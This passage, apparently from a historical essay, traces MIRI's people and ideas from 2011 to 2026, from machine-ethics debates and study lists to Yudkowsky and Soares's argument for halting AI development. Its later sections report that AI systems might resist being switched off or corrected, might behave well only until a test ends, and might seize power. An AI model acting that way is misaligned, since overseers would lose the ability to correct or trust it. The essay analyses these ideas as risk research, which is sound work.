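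The last argument is the weakest, because a story needs something to go wrong. Asimov himself wrote in 1981 that the laws were the only way for rational people to deal with robots. In a 2017 reply to the interview, the blog Conscious Entities called the meaning of "adversarial" unclear. The chapter's explanation is that a rule restraining a machine from outside its goals sets the machine against its makers, who must then keep winning. The blog also defended rules more generally, arguing that nobody can work out all the consequences of an action, so even an ethics based on consequences needs rules in practice.

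Helm's attack on deontology, the family of theories that judges actions by rules and duties, went too far. Helm said that the few philosophers still trying to repair it were mostly the same people who defended intelligent design and the theory that morality consists of God's commands, and that "No one takes them seriously." But *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) describes a 2009 survey of leading philosophy departments in which deontology was one of three standard answers on ethics. In the 2020 survey, where respondents could choose more than one answer, 32% (about 558 people) accepted or leaned towards deontology, compared with 31% for consequentialism and 37% for virtue ethics. Only about 335 accepted or leaned towards theism, so even if all of them were also deontologists, about two in five deontologists were not theists.

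The survey does not show that rules would control a superoptimizer, and Helm may still be right that they would not. But the chapter was more careful, citing machine ethicists who had proposed rule-following machines and praising one attempt to derive Kant's central principle from decision theory.

Helm preferred "indirect normativity", in which a machine's makers give it a way of working out the right values rather than writing them in. For example, instead of telling it "never lie", they might tell it to "follow the rules about honesty that people would endorse if they were fully informed". Coherent extrapolated volition is one such approach. Helm wanted enough indirect normativity for a machine to recover from early misunderstandings and still reach sound principles.

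On consciousness, Helm thought it unwise to build machines that could be wronged, and did not expect anyone to do so by accident. Helm believed it would take "lots of effort and knowledge" and that most developers were ethical enough to avoid it, though some "showboating fool" might try. Helm gave no theory of consciousness to support this view. If consciousness depends on how a system processes information, as many philosophers believe, developers who wanted only a more capable machine might make a conscious one by accident. In the 2020 survey, 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected or leaned against it. The survey had no question on whether this could happen by accident.

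The other interviewee was Ben Goertzel, an AI theorist and chief scientist of a financial prediction firm. He agreed with Helm that Asimov's laws would fail, but they disagreed about what to do next. Goertzel expected good theories of machine ethics to come only after people had built and studied early general systems. He pointed out that the cavemen who invented language did not wait for a theory of it. Helm thought that current understanding was too sparse to start engineering, and that important questions had to move from philosophy into mathematics first. Goertzel's plan is reasonable if early mistakes are small and their lessons carry over to stronger systems. Otherwise Helm's is safer, though it requires everyone else to wait. In practice, developers built language models first and studied their behaviour afterwards.

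### The study list

Helm had already turned this view into advice in *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (January 2013). He wrote that he had first assumed Friendly AI was mostly a programming problem, then found that "it's actually mostly a math problem". Researchers had not yet put most of the theory of self-reference, decisions and general AI into precise form, so programmers had little to implement. Muehlhauser added in the comments that most of the open problems were still philosophy. The work was to turn them into mathematics and then solve them, much as Claude Shannon had turned loose ideas about information into a theory.

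With help from interns, Helm chose 22 subjects and matched them to textbooks, online courses and classes at four universities. The list included cognitive science, linear algebra, probability, machine learning and advanced logic. One commenter thought the list amounted to a double degree in mathematics and computer science.

The logic was there because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that must prove a redesigned version of itself reasons soundly before switching to it therefore cannot give that proof if the new version uses the same axioms. Helm hoped that someone trained in these subjects would find a way round the obstacle.

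Readers objected to several things:

- One pointed out that there were no courses on game theory or on combining people's preferences, which an AI serving many people would need.
- Many argued over Helm's advice to learn functional programming, a style that avoids changing stored data. Helm said that computers could check such programs more easily. A critic called the distinction between programming styles ideological.
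- Another wanted researchers to study what human values are and how the brain implements them. Helm replied that universities taught this badly.
- Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought mathematics useless here. A stable, friendly mind would balance a huge number of weak constraints, he argued, and nobody could prove how such a complex system would behave.

The third objection is hard to dismiss, because Helm's own chapter had called on neuroscientists to find out how the brain encodes values.

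In November 2014, MIRI published a new research guide by Nate Soares, one of its researchers. Helm had listed whatever seemed useful, but Soares included only what readers needed to understand MIRI's current work. He dropped functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum and parallel computing, and machine learning. The guide also left out a standard AI textbook at first, but it was later restored near the bottom.

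A reader who was trying to build a general AI at home told Soares that MIRI's work was no use to him. Soares answered that MIRI's work on Friendly AI was still at the stage computer chess had reached in 1950, when Shannon described how a computer with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, decades before a practical program beat the world champion. The reader thought theory and practical design should advance together, or the theorists might settle on something nobody could build. The language models of the following decade came from deep learning, which Helm's list mentioned only in its last line.

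## What Muehlhauser, Vassar and Yudkowsky did next

### Muehlhauser

Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute for nearly all of Helm's time on its staff. Helm's call had brought him in early in 2011, and one of his first projects as an intern was the institute's first strategic plan. He spent more than a hundred hours on it with the rest of the organisation, and the board ratified it. By November he was Executive Director. A LessWrong reader asked whether having such a recent intern as head would look bad. Muehlhauser said he was not worried and that the institute put people where they could do the most good, however long they had been there.

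He had already changed his mind about whether the institute should publish in mainstream academic journals. In March 2011 he argued that it should, because donors and researchers would then take it more seriously. He moved to the Bay Area in April and soon argued the opposite. He said that journals delayed a paper by four months to two years, that much of an author's work came after acceptance, and that more people read a good blog post. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were waiting for someone to write them up.

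If a donor gave the institute $100 million, Muehlhauser expected to spend it on persuading the world's best mathematicians, physicists, AI researchers and philosophers to work there. According to *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011), the institute had only about $500,000 in the bank that December, with an annual payroll of about $350,000. Muehlhauser also said that if other organisations were doing the same work better, it would make sense for the institute to close and hand over its staff and donors to them.

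Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015. His successor was Nate Soares, who had written the research guide that replaced Helm's study list. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, a question-and-answer session that June, Soares said he had taken over on Monday of the previous week, 1 June. He had never held a professional leadership job before. In *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*, he said that MIRI had "improved greatly under Luke's guidance". Such praise is usual from a successor, but Karnofsky, who had no reason to flatter anyone, had also liked what he saw of MIRI's then-new leadership in 2012.

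Muehlhauser went to work for Karnofsky's grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He started as a research analyst, studying subjects including animal consciousness, forecasting and global catastrophic risks, according to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Luke Muehlhauser*. He is now Managing Director for AI Governance and International Policy, and leads the organization's grants for work on the laws, institutions and international agreements that might make AI safer.

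Until 2026 Muehlhauser also ran Coefficient Giving's grants on AI policy in the United States. He then helped recruit Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to take them over. Coefficient Giving announced the appointment on 9 July in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Muehlhauser's team may still make some of the American grants, but the plan is for Watney to become responsible for all of them.

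Muehlhauser set out his recent views in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), which he posted under his username, lukeprog. He thinks that most of the activities that would improve the outcome of very powerful AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications for them. He gave these examples, among others:

- advising governments on AI policy in important countries that funders have neglected
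- writing better specifications of how AI models should behave
- security software that would help a company detect and block the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model
- tools for spotting dangerous behaviour by AI systems already in use
- ways for companies and countries to calm a crisis between them
- technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

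His remedy is "active grantmaking". The funder first works out what a missing organisation should do, then looks for someone to found it and persuades them to take the money and adapt the plan to their own strengths. Muehlhauser believes this has worked very well, but it takes far more staff time than judging applications, so he wanted to hire many more people.

In May 2026 he returned to the subject in a comment on the forum post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He wrote that generalist grant-making jobs often suit people straight out of university, and that four people he had hired at about that stage had each moved a great deal of money within eighteen months. Another commenter could not see how the funder could be begging for grant-makers while existing organisations still lacked money. More staff will help if nobody has had time to assess those organisations, but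 not if the funder has already assessed and rejected them.

In 2011 Muehlhauser said the institute was short of both researchers and funding. He now has access to far more money and is looking for founders and grant-makers as well as mathematicians.

### Vassar

Michael Vassar was President of the institute when Helm joined the staff. He stepped back a few months later to start a personalised medicine company. In the video of December 2011, Muehlhauser said that Vassar would keep the title of President but take no salary, which had been Vassar's own idea, and that he would still make contacts for the institute and spread its message. But in its written summary, posted on 11 December, the institute said that Vassar had "moved on", and left him out of its list of seven staff.

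Vassar most probably gave up running the institute in late 2011 but kept the title of president for a while, which would reconcile the two accounts. The summary still refers to "our President Michael Vassar" and recommends the video to anyone who wants to know more about the changes. A president without a salary might well not count as staff. He no longer held the title by December 2012, when the Singularity Institute thanked him as a past president. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) confuses matters slightly by saying that he had resigned as CEO more than a year before.

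That newsletter belatedly thanked Vassar, Muehlhauser's predecessor, who had built the Singularity Summit into something valuable enough that Singularity University approached the institute in late 2011 about buying it. Most of the proceeds from the sale were for research, so the conference may have been Vassar's most lasting contribution to MIRI's mathematics.

Vassar's company opened to the public in March 2013 as MetaMed. It appears as Personalized Medicine in the 2011 summary and, presumably, as Panacea Research in the newsletters a year later. Peter Thiel, the institute's largest donor in 2010–11, put $500,000 into the company. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had given the institute about $100,000 around the time of the 2011 Summit, chaired the board.

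MetaMed sold medical research to individual patients. The reporter Deanna Pogorelc described the process in *MetaMed Offers You a Team of Expert Research Physicians* in July 2013. A client talked to a case manager, who collected their medical records and helped them decide what to ask. Researchers then searched the medical literature, checking whether a study's funding might have biased it and whether journals had published only the favourable results. About two weeks later the client received a ten-page report to go through with a doctor. Prices started at around $5,000.

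Vassar's best-documented views on institutions come from this period. He told Pogorelc that health care ignored basic principles of decision-making that businesses took for granted, and that society made too little use of its outstanding scientists. He thought doctors would always be necessary, though not for choosing diagnoses and treatments, and he hoped to automate part of diagnosis. He told Sam Frank, a journalist who wrote about the company for *Harper's Magazine*, that the company was "not really about medicine", and he cared more about showing that reason works.

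The company had closed by April 2015. Tallinn said this was because it never handled enough cases to learn from its results. A member of the founding team later added that it had tried to solve too many problems at once and had too little expertise in biology. It found cases where standard treatment lagged behind the published evidence, but each took a lot of work and helped few people. Its attempt at automated diagnosis stalled because the answers depended on how someone had framed the problem beforehand, and framing every illness this way needed an impractical amount of expert labour.

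MetaMed's failure counts somewhat against the idea that careful reasoners can outdo an established profession, but it was only one company and could have failed for ordinary commercial reasons. No substantial statement by Vassar about AI since then has turned up in a reliable source.

### Yudkowsky and MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the institute in Helm's time and still is. In late 2011 he was spending much of his time on rationality, preparing a curriculum with Anna Salamon for the organisation that became the Center for Applied Rationality. He planned to return to AI full-time once the organisation was running. He was also writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction. To Muehlhauser's surprise, it accounted for perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money raised in the summer 2011 drive, which Helm backed.

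Yudkowsky's view of what to do about AI has changed twice. He founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, then came to fear that a very capable system might be dangerous and began trying to design a safe one. In 2008 he argued that designers should build friendliness in from the start, while accepting that their designs would contain mistakes and that the machine would change as it learned.

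A machine with a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off or altering it, because either could make it less likely to achieve the goal. In 2015 Yudkowsky, Soares and two colleagues published a paper on "corrigibility", which means that an AI lets its makers correct it even when they have given it the wrong goal. They did not find a complete solution.

A lack of money had certainly slowed the institute in 2011, but by this time MIRI had much more than in Helm's day, and its income was still rising. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $2.1 million over two years, and in 2020 it recommended another of $7.7 million over two years. The second grant alone came to nearly $4 million a year, roughly what staff had told Karnofsky in 2011 that a real Friendly AI project might cost. Despite this funding, MIRI told its supporters in December 2020 that the main research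 programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

Yudkowsky turned to the public. He had long doubted that any single event would convince people that the danger from AI was near, and he used a well-known experiment to explain why. When smoke began to fill a room with several people in it, most did not report it because everyone else looked calm. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. He argued that the only such alarm for AI would be the dangerous system itself.

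In an article for *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on training very large AI systems. He wrote that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. This shocked many readers, but it follows from his premise that one superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, so a ban would have to be enforced in every country to protect anyone.

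Yudkowsky and Soares made the full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Little, Brown published on 16 September 2025 and which became a *New York Times* bestseller. It has roughly four steps:

1. Developers do not write a modern AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and nobody can read the resulting goals from the numbers.
2. Training for good behaviour need not produce a wish to behave well. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people invented contraception.
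3. A superintelligence with strange goals would have uses for the resources that people need to live, and would see people as a possible obstacle.
4. People would lose the conflict.

Readers of Helm's chapter with Muehlhauser would have recognized the third and fourth steps, but the first is different. In 2012 the fear was that programmers would write down the wrong values, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares now say that with present methods nobody is writing down values. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's old proposal for what a machine should value, is of little use to developers who cannot reliably give a machine any chosen goal.

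### Whether developers can learn as they go

Many AI researchers think Yudkowsky underrates trial and error. Developers release a model, find out how it misbehaves, and train the next one differently. If capabilities grow in small steps, each model will be only a little stronger than one people have already studied, and trusted models can help check new ones. These researchers also consider evolution a poor comparison, because it involved nothing like developers' constant inspection and correction. Ben Goertzel said something similar when he was interviewed alongside Helm in 2014.

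Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one step, however small, is unlike the others because it makes an AI capable of taking control if it wants to. Until then, its makers survive their mistakes. All the testing has to happen before that step, but the first real trial comes after it. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground and still lose to a fault that appears only in space, where nobody can repair it. A model clever enough to recognise a test might also behave well until the test was over.

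The reply shows that a good record with weaker systems is no guarantee, but it does not establish that everyone would die. If a reader gives each of the four steps a 90% chance of being right, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all four are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Yudkowsky would put each step higher. Most of the disagreement is about the second step, which many critics would put far lower because they expect training to instil roughly the goals that developers want. But someone who put the chance of all four at only 5% would still have good reason to want much more caution, so the case for slowing down does not depend on the certainty in the book's title.

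### The proposed halt

MIRI's priorities moved in the same direction as Yudkowsky's. In January 2024 it announced that it had shifted during 2023 towards policy and public communication, though it would continue some technical research. It wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until researchers understood such systems much better and could secure them against misuse.

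Malo Bourgon, Helm's colleague on the Silicon Valley Gives team, is now MIRI's chief executive, and Soares is its president. Bourgon discussed the proposed agreement with host Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in an episode titled *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, released on 23 May 2026. They also discussed why companies want superintelligence, which might speed up medicine and science but would give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

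Muehlhauser's grants support less drastic measures. Better specifications, security and monitoring would all be useful if companies keep building stronger models, which MIRI wants to prevent. The last item on his list, technology for checking whether other countries have stopped their companies, would also help MIRI's approach, because governments are unlikely to stop their own companies without it. In December 2025, Muehlhauser still counted this technology among the things that too few people were building.
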